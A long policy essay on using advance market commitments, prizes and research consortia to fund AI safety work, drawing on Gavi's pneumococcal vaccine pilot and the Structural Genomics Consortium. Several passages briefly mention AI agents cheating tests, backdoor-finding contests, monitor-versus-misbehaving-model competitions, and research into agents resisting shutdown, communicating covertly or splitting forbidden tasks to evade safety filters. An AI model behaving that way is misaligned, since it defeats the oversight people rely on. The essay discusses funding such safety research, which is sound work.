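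An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150. Once a fault has good benchmarks, a single company may therefore be able to afford to search for a remedy alone. Shared money would then do more good if spent on the benchmarks. Several funders could write a profile for a benchmark with three requirements: it must expose the fault in models known to have it, its scores must not simply rise with general ability, and models must be unlikely to recognise it as a test. Researchers can already check the first two, and a grant to work out how to check the third would have its own deliverable.

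## The pneumococcal vaccine commitment and the need for a buyer

A product can meet its specification and still reach nobody if the people who need it cannot afford it. Donors have tried to solve this problem with an advance market commitment, a binding promise made before a product is available at scale to buy or subsidise it if it meets a stated specification.

The pilot was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, meningitis and sepsis. The WHO estimated in 2007 that it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. That year Italy, the UK, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Italy promised the most, $635 million, and the Gates Foundation promised $50 million. The World Bank held the money. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, launched the commitment in 2009.

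### How the commitment worked

Under Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011), a qualifying vaccine had to cover strains responsible for at least 60% of serious pneumococcal infections in the region, including three that were especially common in poor countries. It could require no more than three doses in an infant's first year, and it had to keep for two years in a refrigerator. The WHO checked its quality, and an independent committee then decided whether it met the specification. Nobody could appeal the decision. The committee could loosen the specification if no manufacturer could meet it in time, but could never tighten it. A company therefore ran no risk that donors would raise the standard after it had spent years on a vaccine.

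A manufacturer with a qualifying vaccine signed a contract with UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, to have a fixed number of doses available every year for ten years. It received $7 for each of the early doses. Gavi and the country using the vaccine paid up to $3.50 of that, and the donors' fund paid the rest. Once the manufacturer had used up its share of the fund, it had to go on supplying the vaccine for $3.50 or less, although the committee could raise that cap for inflation. The size of the share depended on the manufacturer's pledge:

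share of the fund = $1.5 billion × (doses pledged per year ÷ 200 million)

Gavi's target for annual demand was 200 million doses. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each pledged 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, so each was entitled to 15% of the subsidy, or $225 million. At $3.50 a dose, that money subsidised about 64 million doses, or 21% of the 300 million each had promised over ten years. If UNICEF bought all 300 million at the capped price, the company would receive $1.05 billion plus the $225 million subsidy, an average of $4.25 a dose. Under the same formula, the Serum Institute of India pledged 10 million doses a year in 2020, or 5% of the target, and received a $75 million share.

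The donors guaranteed the price much more firmly than the quantity. Under the standard contract, UNICEF had to buy 20% of a manufacturer's annual pledge in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. For a pledge of 30 million doses a year, that comes to 13.5 million doses, worth $94.5 million. After that, UNICEF bought what it judged countries would need, and the manufacturer bore the risk of low demand.

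Gavi tied each company's share of the fund to the supply it pledged, an idea that came from economic theory. A vaccine factory is expensive, and after a company builds one, a large buyer can push the price down towards the cost of production. A company that expects this will build a small factory or none, which economists call a hold-up problem. Setting the price in advance helps, but Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, show that a simple subsidy per dose isn't enough when there is only one supplier. At $3.50 a dose, the fund would have paid for about 429 million doses. A lone supplier making 50 million a year would have collected the whole $1.5 billion in under nine years. Doubling its capacity would only have brought in the same sum in about half the time, giving it little reason to build a second factory. Gavi's formula gave companies a stronger reason to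 expand, because a company that doubled its pledge would receive twice as much from the fund.

### What the donors got for their money

Gavi counts more than 215 million children immunised in 60 countries by the end of 2019. Kremer and colleagues, who were in the group of economists that helped design the pilot, used a figure of 150 million and put the number of lives saved at about 700,000. Gavi reports that in the 57 countries it now tracks, the share of infants receiving all three doses rose from 56% in 2019 to 75% in 2024, mostly because India completed its rollout.

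The vaccine saves lives, but the commitment was only one of the reasons that children received it. The WHO had already recommended the vaccine, and Gavi spent $3.3 billion of its own money on pneumococcal vaccines between 2009 and 2020, more than twice the donors' fund. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe what would have happened without the commitment. Their best substitute was a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. They calculate that at the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised.

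The two vaccines differ in more than their funding, but the comparison suggests that the commitment sped up delivery. Gavi's final evaluation reached a similar conclusion after comparing three other vaccines. It found no evidence that the commitment had accelerated research on new vaccines. The commitment did encourage manufacturers to put several doses in one vial, which reduced the cost per dose and the refrigerator space needed.

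Critics had made the point about research years earlier. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) notes in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000. Poor countries went without it because of its price, and other manufacturers had begun developing their own versions before the commitment existed. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the fund. MSF argues that they expanded their factories only enough to fill their contracts, and shortages delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries between 2012 and 2014.

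MSF also thinks the price was too high, and that Gavi could have negotiated a lower one if it had made the companies disclose their costs. Kremer and colleagues reply that donors had far more to lose by offering too little than by offering too much, because if the companies had refused, children would have died without a vaccine worth many times its price. On one set of assumptions, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 even if offering $2 carried only a 4% risk of refusal, though the 4% figure depends heavily on how donors would have spent the savings.

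The vaccine was a bargain at $3.50, but the donors probably still overpaid at least one company. Kremer and colleagues concede this, because both companies kept supplying the vaccine after the price fell to $2.90 and one of them probably had much higher costs than the other. The case for a generous price depends on knowing what the product is worth. Clinical trials had shown what a pneumococcal vaccine could do, but a donor who overpaid for an AI safety tool of unknown value could not tell whether the tool was still worth the price.

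### Close and distant products

When economists first proposed advance market commitments, their main example was a malaria vaccine, which did not exist. The pilot's designers chose a pneumococcal vaccine that was nearly ready. Kremer and colleagues consider this difference important enough to treat the two cases separately.

A technologically distant product still needs a discovery. The funder cannot tell which approach will work, and researchers usually know more about their chances than they reveal. Promising money for a result helps because the funder does not have to choose an approach in advance. But the funder also cannot foresee exactly what the product will be like, so it risks paying for something that meets the specification but nobody wants. Kremer and colleagues therefore recommend that countries pay part of the price of a distant product, to test whether they find it useful.

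A technologically close product is already in late trials. The funder can see from published results that it probably works, and the remaining problem is to get someone to build enough factories. At this stage, the companies' private knowledge is about their costs, which is why the price of the pneumococcal vaccine was so contentious.

In *How to Shape a Market*, a Statecraft interview, Snyder explains that pneumococcus was chosen because the pilot needed to succeed visibly. If a commitment doubled the chance of a malaria vaccine from 10% to 20%, that would be an excellent result, but four times out of five the public would still see only a failure. The new pneumococcal vaccines were improved versions of one that already earned good money in rich countries, and Snyder says companies would probably have developed them anyway.

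Politics also favours products that are nearly ready. A company with a vaccine in late trials has more reason to lobby for a commitment than a laboratory with an early idea, and a minister gains little from a success that comes after they leave office. Kremer and colleagues believe a distant target might do more good overall. They suggest launching several commitments at once, so that politicians can point to early successes while the harder work continues.

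The pilot is therefore good evidence that a purchase commitment can get factories built, but poor evidence that one can bring about a discovery, even in medicine. A funder also can't simply reuse the same contract for a harder problem. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) found, in a formal model, that the best design differs markedly with the product's stage of development. For instance, Gavi wanted competition, so the pilot reserved money for manufacturers that entered late. For a product that is still far from ready, reserving money for latecomers makes it less attractive to be first.

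### Proposals for AI safety

In 2026 several writers proposed pull funding for AI safety. They expected Anthropic's founders and staff to have billions of dollars to give away once the company went public, and they doubted that the field's few grant-makers could read enough proposals to spend it well. With pull funding, researchers compete for payment by producing results, so the funder doesn't have to choose among them in advance.

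One proposal includes an advance market commitment for tools that don't fit neatly into either research or commerce, such as software for auditing models and for interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers. If a vendor built a tool to specification, donors would top up the price that AI companies paid for it, up to some total. The proposal also includes a prize of at least $100 million for a "hard, legible target", which it does not specify, and a steady supply of bounties. These are small prizes of $50,000 to $500,000 for defined tasks, such as reproducing a paper's central claim or building a working benchmark.

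Oscar Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, makes a more cautious case. He thinks prizes work when nobody can predict the winner and anyone can verify a solution. In 2004, the US defence research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless car that could cross a stretch of desert. No car finished. DARPA doubled the prize, and in 2005 five cars completed a new course. DARPA did not need to know in advance which team had the best idea, or need experts to judge whether a car had finished.

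Delaney adds some reasons specific to AI. Donors whose investments are growing quickly could pay more by paying later, and more capable AI systems might by then help with the judging. Independent judges would also make it easier for researchers to accept money that originally came from employees of an AI company.

The argument about investment returns is weaker than it looks. Suppose a donor can turn $1 million into $2 million in a year and offers the larger sum as a prize. As a reader of Delaney's post pointed out, a researcher who could earn the same return would value $1 million now and $2 million in a year equally. The donor gains only if waiting costs the researchers less than it earns the donor, and waiting is expensive for a small non-profit with salaries to pay. Pfizer and GSK could finance their own trials, but even the Serum Institute had substantial push funding for its vaccine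 before it won a share of the commitment. Delaney accepts that some researchers would need grants as well as prizes.

He also lists drawbacks for the field as a whole. Teams competing for a prize have a reason to hide early results and failed approaches, so they repeat one another's work. A large prize may also draw people away from more important problems. He suggests smaller payments for partial results, on condition that the team publishes them.

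He is most doubtful about alignment, where he is pessimistic that anyone can describe a solution, even to a narrow part of the problem, in enough detail for a technical prize. He also considers a grand prize, perhaps worth billions, that a diverse panel of safety researchers would award once they were highly confident that alignment was solved. But he expects progress to come in many small steps, which makes a single prize at the end a poor fit.

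### Who would pay, and for what

The buyers of pneumococcal vaccine wanted it but could not afford it, so a subsidy was the right remedy. The likely buyers of tools for auditing AI models are the companies that train the models, and frontier AI companies can afford such tools. If one of them doesn't buy a good tool, it may be because it doesn't want the results, and a discount will not change that.

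These companies do have uses for safety tools. Interpretability can help an engineer find out why a model repeats an error, and a company has commercial reasons to catch dangerous behaviour before its customers do. Tools that are useful for debugging may already have a market, in which case a donor's top-up would mostly pay for purchases that would have happened anyway. The tools that lack buyers are those meant mainly to show outsiders something the company would prefer them not to know.

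A subsidy for those tools could even encourage weaker audits. If two auditing tools meet the specification and donors cover the extra cost of both, the company can choose the one that finds fewer embarrassing faults. Its willingness to pay part of the price may therefore be evidence that the inspection is lenient, whereas a health ministry's willingness to pay part of the price of a vaccine is evidence that the vaccine is useful.

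Companies sometimes pay for public benefits they have no direct use for. *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* describes Frontier, a $925 million commitment, launched in 2022, to buy the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. Its founding buyers included Stripe and Alphabet. Total spending on carbon removal before then was only $30 million. So a market can start with buyers whose main aim is to help create it. But removing carbon dioxide does not produce bad news about the companies paying for it, so Frontier's buyers have nothing to fear from a supplier that does its job well.

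Donors could avoid the conflict by buying the tools themselves and giving them to a government institute or a third-party evaluator. But many interpretability tools work only with access to a model's internal parameters, which the company controls. UNICEF could deliver a vaccine to any country that asked for it, whereas an evaluator given one of these tools would still need the company's permission to use it. A purchase commitment for such tools would therefore have to come with an access agreement, signed before the vendor starts work.

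### Certification and the letter of the specification

Gavi could rely on the WHO, which already had a procedure for approving vaccines, and on the independent committee, which could compare each product with a written list. Safety tools have no equivalent of the WHO, and an expert panel could only partly replace it. The panel for Delaney's grand prize could be confident and wrong for the same reasons as the researchers it was judging. Delaney also warns that contestants may learn what a panel likes and aim for that.

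Certification is easier when the judges have planted the answer, because that leaves little room for dispute. Delaney cites a $50,000 competition run by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who trained a hidden trigger into a model and challenged people to find it. Such a competition is a sensible way to pay for better search methods, but, as with deception detectors, a method that finds planted faults may miss those that arise on their own.

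Any contract that pays for results also encourages people to meet its terms without fully serving its purpose. The vaccine manufacturers did this mildly when they built only enough capacity to fulfill their contracts. Chen and colleagues caught AI agents cheating even with no prize to win. A team competing for $100 million would have much stronger reasons to look for gaps between what the judges measure and what the judges want.

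Gavi's rule against tightening the specification would be dangerous in such a competition. It worked for vaccines because the requirements were well understood and the main risk was that donors would change their minds. In AI safety, the judges might discover halfway through that a tool could pass every test while missing the behaviour that mattered. Under Gavi's rule they would have to pay for that tool anyway, but letting them change the rules would give investors good reason to doubt that the prize would ever be paid.

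Donors could reduce this conflict but not remove it. They could keep some tests secret and announce from the start that a rival team will attack each entry. They could also spread the payments over several years of use and stop them if the tool fails. Gavi's contracts similarly allowed it to suspend payments if a regulator withdrew a vaccine's licence. These measures all work better when failure is visible, and it is easier to show that a lock is broken than that a claim about a model's intentions is false.

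### Goods that could have a market

The same three questions, about the buyer, the certifier and the wording, give different answers for different goods.

| Good | Likely buyer | Can an outsider certify it? | Best form of pull funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices that verify or restrict how a data centre uses its chips | Governments, or donors building a stockpile | Largely, by measuring and attacking them | Purchase commitment |
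| Hardware that protects models from theft | AI companies and cloud providers | Largely, by attacking it | Purchase commitment for protection beyond what companies already buy |
| Monitors that flag harmful actions by a model | AI companies | Partly, using planted examples | Prize, with some tests kept secret |
| Interpretability and auditing tools | AI companies, evaluators and governments | Only for narrow tasks | Bounties |
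| A general solution to alignment | Unclear | No | Probably none |

Delaney considers verification devices the most promising category. His main example is equipment that would let a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has argued for fitting such equipment to data centres. A funder could specify the equipment's cost and the speed at which the centre must still run models, then hire engineers to try to get round the restriction. Delaney suggests a prize for a working prototype or a commitment to buy a set number of devices.

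This is also the case where Gavi's formula would be most useful. Governments that agreed to restrict AI training would need many devices quickly, and no manufacturer would build a factory on the chance of such an agreement. Donors could give each manufacturer a share of a fund in proportion to the annual output it pledged. The agreement might never come, and the devices would then stay in a warehouse. Even then, the stockpile might have some value, because governments are more likely to agree to a restriction they can enforce immediately.

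Security hardware has a more natural buyer, since an AI company loses a great deal if someone steals its best model. Donors should therefore leave ordinary protection to the companies and pay only for the additional protection that society needs, for example against a hostile state. It is hard for donors to tell the two apart, because AI companies know more about their security plans than any donor does, just as vaccine manufacturers knew more about their costs than Gavi did.

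Neither kind of hardware is as close to completion as the pneumococcal vaccine was. Attackers will also look for weaknesses in a security device, so its certificate would need renewing. Still, engineers can describe what the hardware must do and show when it fails, so it is reasonable to spend a few million dollars on an experiment before anyone commits a hundred million.

Monitors are an intermediate case. Delaney proposes a contest in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one that its makers have trained to misbehave. The supervisor would have to catch a minimum share of malicious actions within a fixed computing budget. The winner would have shown that it could control that particular model. A donor would be unwise to promise to buy thousands of copies on that evidence, but a prize could be worthwhile.

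Bounties suit smaller research tasks because a mistake in the terms costs less and the funder can correct it in the next bounty. The terms still need careful wording, because a bounty paid only for a successful reproduction gives researchers a reason to find that the original paper was right. The funder should instead pay for any competent attempt, whatever the result, which makes the bounty close to an ordinary grant paid at the end.

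Large commitments take years to set up, which is another reason to start small. Economists published a detailed plan for vaccine commitments in 2005, donors made their pledges in 2007, and Gavi launched the pilot in 2009 and signed the first contracts in 2010. Vaccine science changed slowly enough for the plan to remain relevant. A specification for interpretability tools might be out of date well before five years had passed, and Delaney notes that one technique that was once popular has already lost favour. Coefficient Giving believes powerful AI may arrive within a few years, in which case five years of preparation could use up all the time available.

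### Demand created by law

A legislature can create a buyer without donors. When the United States set strict limits on car exhaust in 1970, manufacturers had to comply, and most fitted catalytic converters from the 1975 models onwards. Drivers had shown little interest in paying for cleaner exhaust, but the law made manufacturers customers for the technology whether or not they wanted it. A subsidy for AI auditing tools cannot compel anyone to buy them.

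Illinois SB 315 could have a similar effect on a small scale, since it requires annual audits of AI developers from 2028. Auditing firms can hire and train staff in advance with some confidence that clients will come, which is much of what Gavi's commitment did for vaccine factories. The audited companies pay for the audits. But a statute is less secure than a contract, because legislators can amend or delay it, and an auditor that had expanded to meet the expected demand would have no claim against them.

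Only a few companies train frontier models, so one audit each per year is a small market. A vendor might struggle to recover the cost of an expensive new tool unless other states adopted similar rules. A duty to buy an audit also doesn't create demand for a good one. Volkswagen cheated even though car manufacturers had to meet a numerical emissions limit. If an auditor only has to confirm that a company followed its own written policy, the company has no reason to pay for difficult tests of its models and an incentive to choose the cheapest acceptable auditor. The auditor would also have the usual conflict of interest, because its income would depend on the company it inspects.

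Donors could use a modest purchase commitment to make legally required audits more rigorous. Suppose they set aside $20 million and a target of 40 rigorous audits a year, which would include tests on the model itself and use a method approved by a public body. Under Gavi's formula, an evaluator that pledged six audits a year would be entitled to 15% of the fund, or $3 million. Over five years, that would add $100,000 to the fee for each of its 30 audits. Companies would hire evaluators because the law requires audits, and the subsidy would help pay for tests that the law did not demand.

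The companies would still have to agree to the stricter audit, and some would refuse. Once evaluators had shown they could apply the stricter standard, a legislature could require it by law, and donors would no longer need to pay the subsidy.

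## The Structural Genomics Consortium and what companies contribute

Since 2003, governments, competing drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a large British medical charity, have paid the Structural Genomics Consortium to do basic research that nobody may patent. The consortium gives its results away, so it has never needed a buyer for them. It is the strongest counterexample to the claim that biomedical partnerships only try to develop products.

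Most of the Structural Genomics Consortium's early work was on the shapes of human proteins. A chemist who knows the position of every atom in a protein can look for a pocket where a drug might fit. To find those positions, researchers usually make a pure sample of the protein, grow crystals from it and measure how the crystals scatter X-rays, and any of these steps can fail. The consortium's *FAQ for Non-Scientists* puts the cost of a new structure at up to $1 million and claims that a structure can bring a new medicine forward by 18 months or more.

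### How the consortium works

In 2010 the Structural Genomics Consortium had eight funders: GSK, Merck, Novartis, the Wellcome Trust, two Canadian research funders, Ontario and Sweden. According to the consortium's 2010 presentation *Setting up partnerships to discover drug targets*, the funders had agreed on a goal of 1,000 structures of human proteins relevant to medicine and 100 of proteins in parasites. The funders nominated the proteins, and laboratories in Oxford, Toronto and Stockholm determined their structures.

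Rivals could learn a good deal about a drug company's research plans from the proteins it nominates for study. The Structural Genomics Consortium's *Open Science Policy* has no rule on who may see the funders' nominations. It requires scientists to publish the general aims and expected results of each project at the start, so rivals can learn what the consortium is working on, but not necessarily who asked for it.

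When the Structural Genomics Consortium later invited nominations from scientists more widely, it did set a rule on disclosure. The University of Oxford could publish the list of nominated genes and statistics on the kinds of organisation that had nominated them, but it would not pass on a nominator's details without consent. Scientists ranked these nominations by the strength of the gene's link to a disease, the plausibility of a treatment, the need for research tools and the prospects for collaboration.

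The consortium releases its results quickly. It deposited each structure in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive, as soon as the structure met set quality criteria, often months before anyone had written a paper about it. *Bermuda Principles meet structural biology* (2008) reports that early release had not limited the scientists' ability to publish. The title refers to a 1996 agreement among gene sequencers to publish DNA data within a day.

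Consortium scientists may not patent a project's results or let a collaborator restrict their use in research. This policy covers all of a scientist's research projects while they hold a consortium post, including projects that someone else pays for. A scientist who wants an exception must ask the board, and if it refuses they must either turn down the project or resign. The funders, however, can use the published results in their own laboratories and patent what they invent there.

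By 2013 the consortium had produced 1,195 protein structures, 98 antibodies, and 17 chemical probes and similar compounds, according to *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships*. A chemical probe is a molecule that blocks or alters one protein while leaving most others alone, so researchers can see what that protein does. Chemists commonly require a probe to be at least 30 times more potent against its target than against related proteins.

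The Structural Genomics Consortium now claims on its website that its scientists solved "thousands" of human protein structures in its first ten years, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 1,195. But anyone can check the claim by counting the entries in the archive.

### Why rival companies paid

A company could have let its competitors pay and then downloaded the results, but it would have lost the right to nominate proteins. With thousands of human proteins still poorly understood, it might have waited years for the one it cared about.

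Sharing the work was also cheap. If three companies each solved the same $1 million structure in secret, they would spend a total of $3 million. If eight funders split the cost of solving it once evenly, each would pay $125,000. *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way to Accelerate Drug Discovery* lists less duplication, shared risk and very low transaction costs among the advantages. Without patents there are few terms to negotiate, and the consortium has sent out tens of thousands of gene clones and thousands of samples of its chemical inhibitors.

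The companies gave up little in return. A protein structure is many years away from a medicine, which the companies could still compete to develop. Publication also gave them some protection against competitors' patents, because something already in a public archive is harder to patent.

The consortium therefore shows that a partnership can work without a buyer when its funders want to use the results themselves. However, it had an agreed deliverable, and a protein's structure was unlikely to harm any sponsor's interests.

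Solving many structures didn't guarantee that they would be useful. *The SGC beyond structural genomics* concedes that the promise of using structures to find drug-like molecules efficiently "remains largely unfulfilled". In its fourth funding phase the consortium adopted a new unit of output, the Target Enabling Package, which combines the materials, tests and data that a chemist needs to start work on a protein linked to a disease. Some of the structures' value also came from an unplanned use. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, on the Protein Data Bank, to which the consortium and many others had contributed.

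### Looking for a unit of safety research

Protein structures are all roughly the same kind of result, so funders could set a target number and check whether it was met. Alignment papers vary more, and a thousand of them might include one important theorem and several hundred minor variations on a benchmark. A correct structure of a human protein from 2005 is also still correct, whereas a detailed description of an AI model's internal workings loses much of its use when the company replaces the model.

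The Target Enabling Package is a more promising precedent than the structure, because safety researchers also need shared tools. In June 2026 Google DeepMind, Google.org (Google's charitable arm), Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation (a charity) offered up to $10 million for research on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The funders want to know what happens when millions of agents with different owners negotiate and trade with one another. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), which announced the funding, doesn't break the sum down by funder.

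One priority is testbeds, such as simulated markets in which researchers can watch many agents interact. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* says that a testbed should handle a realistic number of agents, reproduce the behaviour of the most capable ones, contain any dangerous behaviour and let other researchers repeat the experiment. Its designers should also be able to say when its results apply to real use. Funders could count the testbeds that met these requirements, but they would still need experts to judge realism, and one excellent testbed might be more useful than ten adequate ones.

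### Open release and its limits

The consortium's rule of releasing everything promptly would be risky for some of the research in the multi-agent call. Schmidt Sciences invites tests of whether groups of agents can resist being shut down, communicate covertly, or split a forbidden task into pieces that look harmless to each agent's safety filter. A paper explaining exactly how to split a task this way would help criminals get past the filters as well as helping developers fix them.

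Biology, like AI, can produce findings that are dangerous to publish. In 2011, after two teams made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, an American advisory board recommended that journals leave out the details. The board reversed its position in 2012 after reviewing revised versions of the papers. The consortium could adopt a simple rule because a protein structure is rarely dangerous in itself.

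Computer security has a compromise that works in many cases. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not the maker has fixed it. AI safety funders could adopt a similar rule, which would give a company time to act without letting it block publication. The rule would work less well for a fault that nobody knows how to train out of a model. Someone independent of the company would then have to decide whether to extend the delay.

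Safety methods can also make models more capable. To make models do what people want, alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method also made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell. Drug companies paid the consortium in the hope of this kind of commercial benefit, but a safety funder may worry that releasing such methods openly will speed up the development of the systems it is trying to make safe.

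Schmidt Sciences deals with this by excluding proposals whose main contribution is better performance, "regardless of framing". It also excludes work on agents' general ability to cooperate, which is sensible because agents that cooperate well may also collude well. But these exclusions apply only to proposals, so they don't cover what a grantee should do on discovering, halfway through, that a safety method also makes agents far more capable. Keeping such a method secret has a downside too, since other developers would go without the safety improvement.

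#### What joint calls require

| | Structural Genomics Consortium | Multi-agent safety call | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No patents on project results | Awardee normally keeps the intellectual property | Recipient keeps it under the government's contract; other funders may differ |
| Publication | Prompt release of data and materials | No general requirement in the call; funders may add terms to an award | No guaranteed right; restrictions decided case by case |
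| Dangerous findings | No special rule in the open science policy | Testbeds must be secure, but the call has no rule on publication | No general rule in the published guidance |

The multi-agent call relies largely on researchers' ordinary wish to publish. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* explains that Schmidt Sciences runs the call, typically pays in one-year gifts and does not seek ownership of the results. Only non-profit institutions can lead projects, which last one or two years and can receive up to $1 million. These terms are flexible, but a company funding a project could attach its own conditions, and payments after the first year depend partly on progress.

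ARIA requires more openness in part of *Scaling Trust*, its own programme of nearly £50 million. One track funds open-source agents and reusable components that anyone can build on. A single funder can insist on openness more easily than five funders with different lawyers can, but the consortium's eight funders, including three rival drug companies, managed to do so.

Google DeepMind and its partners all consider applications to the multi-agent call, so a company can help choose research that may reflect badly on its own agents. Drug companies also influenced the consortium's choice of topics, but GSK had no reason to prefer that a protein it nominated turn out to have one shape rather than another. If GSK left a protein off its list, another funder could nominate it. An AI company has more reason to avoid certain questions, and if it is the only AI company funding a call, there is no competitor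 among the funders to raise them.

### Gifts that a company can take back

Drug companies have also given the consortium and its partners compounds from their own laboratories. *Donated chemical probes for open science* (Müller, Ackloo and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheme in which seven companies, including Bayer and Pfizer, supplied probes with their test data and matching inactive compounds for comparison. *Target 2035* (Ackloo, Antolin and colleagues, 2023) reports similar contributions to an international effort to create a research tool for every human protein.

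A company can stop sending out samples of a compound, but it can't withdraw the published formula. Another chemist can use the formula to make more, at some cost, and test it in ways the company would dislike. The company also doesn't learn about each experiment as it happens.

With most frontier AI models, researchers never receive the model itself. They use credit to send questions to the company's computers and get answers back, so the company can record every question. In 2025 OpenAI normally kept these records for up to 30 days to look for abuse, though some customers could arrange an exception. Anthropic's practice that year was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Once a model is retired, outsiders can no longer repeat experiments on it.

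Companies sometimes withdraw access for commercial reasons. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding start-up Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its models with less than a week's notice. The case shows how quickly a company can withdraw access when its contract allows it, though Windsurf was a paying customer, not a research group, and a negotiated research agreement might offer better protection.

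These powers matter most when the company giving the credits is also the subject of the research. If its staff can read the researchers' questions, they can work out which faults the researchers are looking for and train the model to pass those particular tests. Third-party evaluators, who also depend on companies for access, have the same problem. A research agreement could reduce the problem by keeping the model version unchanged during a project, limiting who may read the records and guaranteeing the right to publish.

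When an AI company publishes a model's parameters, its gift is much more like a compound, because anyone can copy the parameters and the company can't recall the copies. Researchers can run the model privately for as long as they like. But anyone can also remove its safeguards, so there is a good reason not to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers sponsored access to "trusted developers", and Research & Development World reports that these are outside developers whom the company has vetted. The restriction protects the public, and it also lets OpenAI decide who can use the model.

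### Two pledges in October 2026

The AI Biosecurity Lab will rely heavily on this kind of access. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (24 October 2026) describes an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The British government has promised £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies are not giving cash.

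The companies' control over access is less of a problem while the lab uses their models to make vaccines than it would be if the lab studied how much the same models could help an attacker. The lab's broad remit appears to allow such studies. The Cabinet Office has not published the terms for the credits, including who may read the lab's questions or what happens if a company withdraws a model. It has promised a scientific advisory committee but has not yet named the members.

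NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, made its pledge ten days earlier, on 14 October. It promised British safety and security research $250 million of computing over five years, or $50 million a year. It said most would go to the wider research community, with a share for Imperial College London and two new public laboratories, BOLD at Oxford and SOFAIR at University College London. Cloud companies that use NVIDIA's equipment will provide the computing, but NVIDIA has yet to choose them or agree the commercial terms.

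NVIDIA has less control than a company supplying its own closed model, because researchers can run many different models on rented chips. It still has an interest in the results. Some of the research will use NVIDIA's own security software, and spending the donation with its cloud partners supports its customers. The line between safety and capability is also unclear at BOLD. UKRI, the government's main research funding body, wants the laboratory to find new ways to build AI, and lists efficiency and openness as goals, along with closer alignment with what people need.

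Neither model credits nor computing time can pay a salary. UKRI is starting BOLD and SOFAIR with about £8 million each, and DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper more reliable* says that £2 million of each laboratory's money is set aside for hiring at least ten doctoral students. NVIDIA's $50 million a year of computing (about £37 million) is more than twice the two laboratories' combined starting funds, although most of it will go elsewhere. Some of the computing could go unused if there isn't enough money for researchers.

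#### How much the gifts are worth

NVIDIA describes its donation as "valued at" $250 million but doesn't explain the valuation. The Cabinet Office likewise doesn't explain how the £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic was valued. The same credits can have at least three values: the list price, the price a large customer would negotiate, and the company's cost of running the model. A company will usually prefer to announce the list price.

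For a recipient, the value also depends on how much it uses and what it would otherwise have paid:

value to the recipient = list price × share used × (price it would otherwise pay ÷ list price)

Suppose the lab uses 60% of the £200 million in credits, and could have bought the same access at half the list price. The credits are then worth £200 million × 0.6 × 0.5, or £60 million. The companies' share of the lab's resources falls from two-thirds of £300 million to three-eighths of £160 million. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how heavily a company's apparent contribution can depend on a figure that only the company can check. The true value could also be higher than the list price if the companies provide restricted models that the lab couldn't buy.

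Biomedical partnerships have the same problem with chemists' time and compounds. From 2014, the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and Europe's drug industry, required its companies to value in-kind contributions at cost, using their usual accounting methods, and have an outside auditor certify the figures. An AI partnership could do the same and also report how much credit researchers had used each year. The Alignment Project could do this for its Amazon credits.

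#### Whether medical aims attract more money

OpenAI's £100 million for the AI Biosecurity Lab is about 18 times the £5.6 million it gave the Alignment Project, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The alignment money was a grant, while the £100 million is in computing, credits and access, which may cost OpenAI far less to provide than their stated value. The gap is therefore weak evidence that AI companies give more readily to medicine than to research on their own models.

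It is reasonable to expect such a preference because vaccine research is popular, seldom produces embarrassing findings about the company's models, and can demonstrate a product. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents GPT-Rosalind, which the company had launched that April, as part of its effort to improve health. Reid (2026), *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic*, quotes Anthropic's Matt Clifford, formerly the Prime Minister's AI adviser, as saying the lab would "contribute to the safe deployment of AI across industry and society".

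The government's other spending that day fits the same pattern, though weakly. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports an extra £120 million for the UK AI Security Institute, which tests the companies' models, and lists no new company contribution to go with it. But a government may prefer to pay for such tests itself, and a regulator or evaluator has good reason to refuse gifts from the companies it examines.

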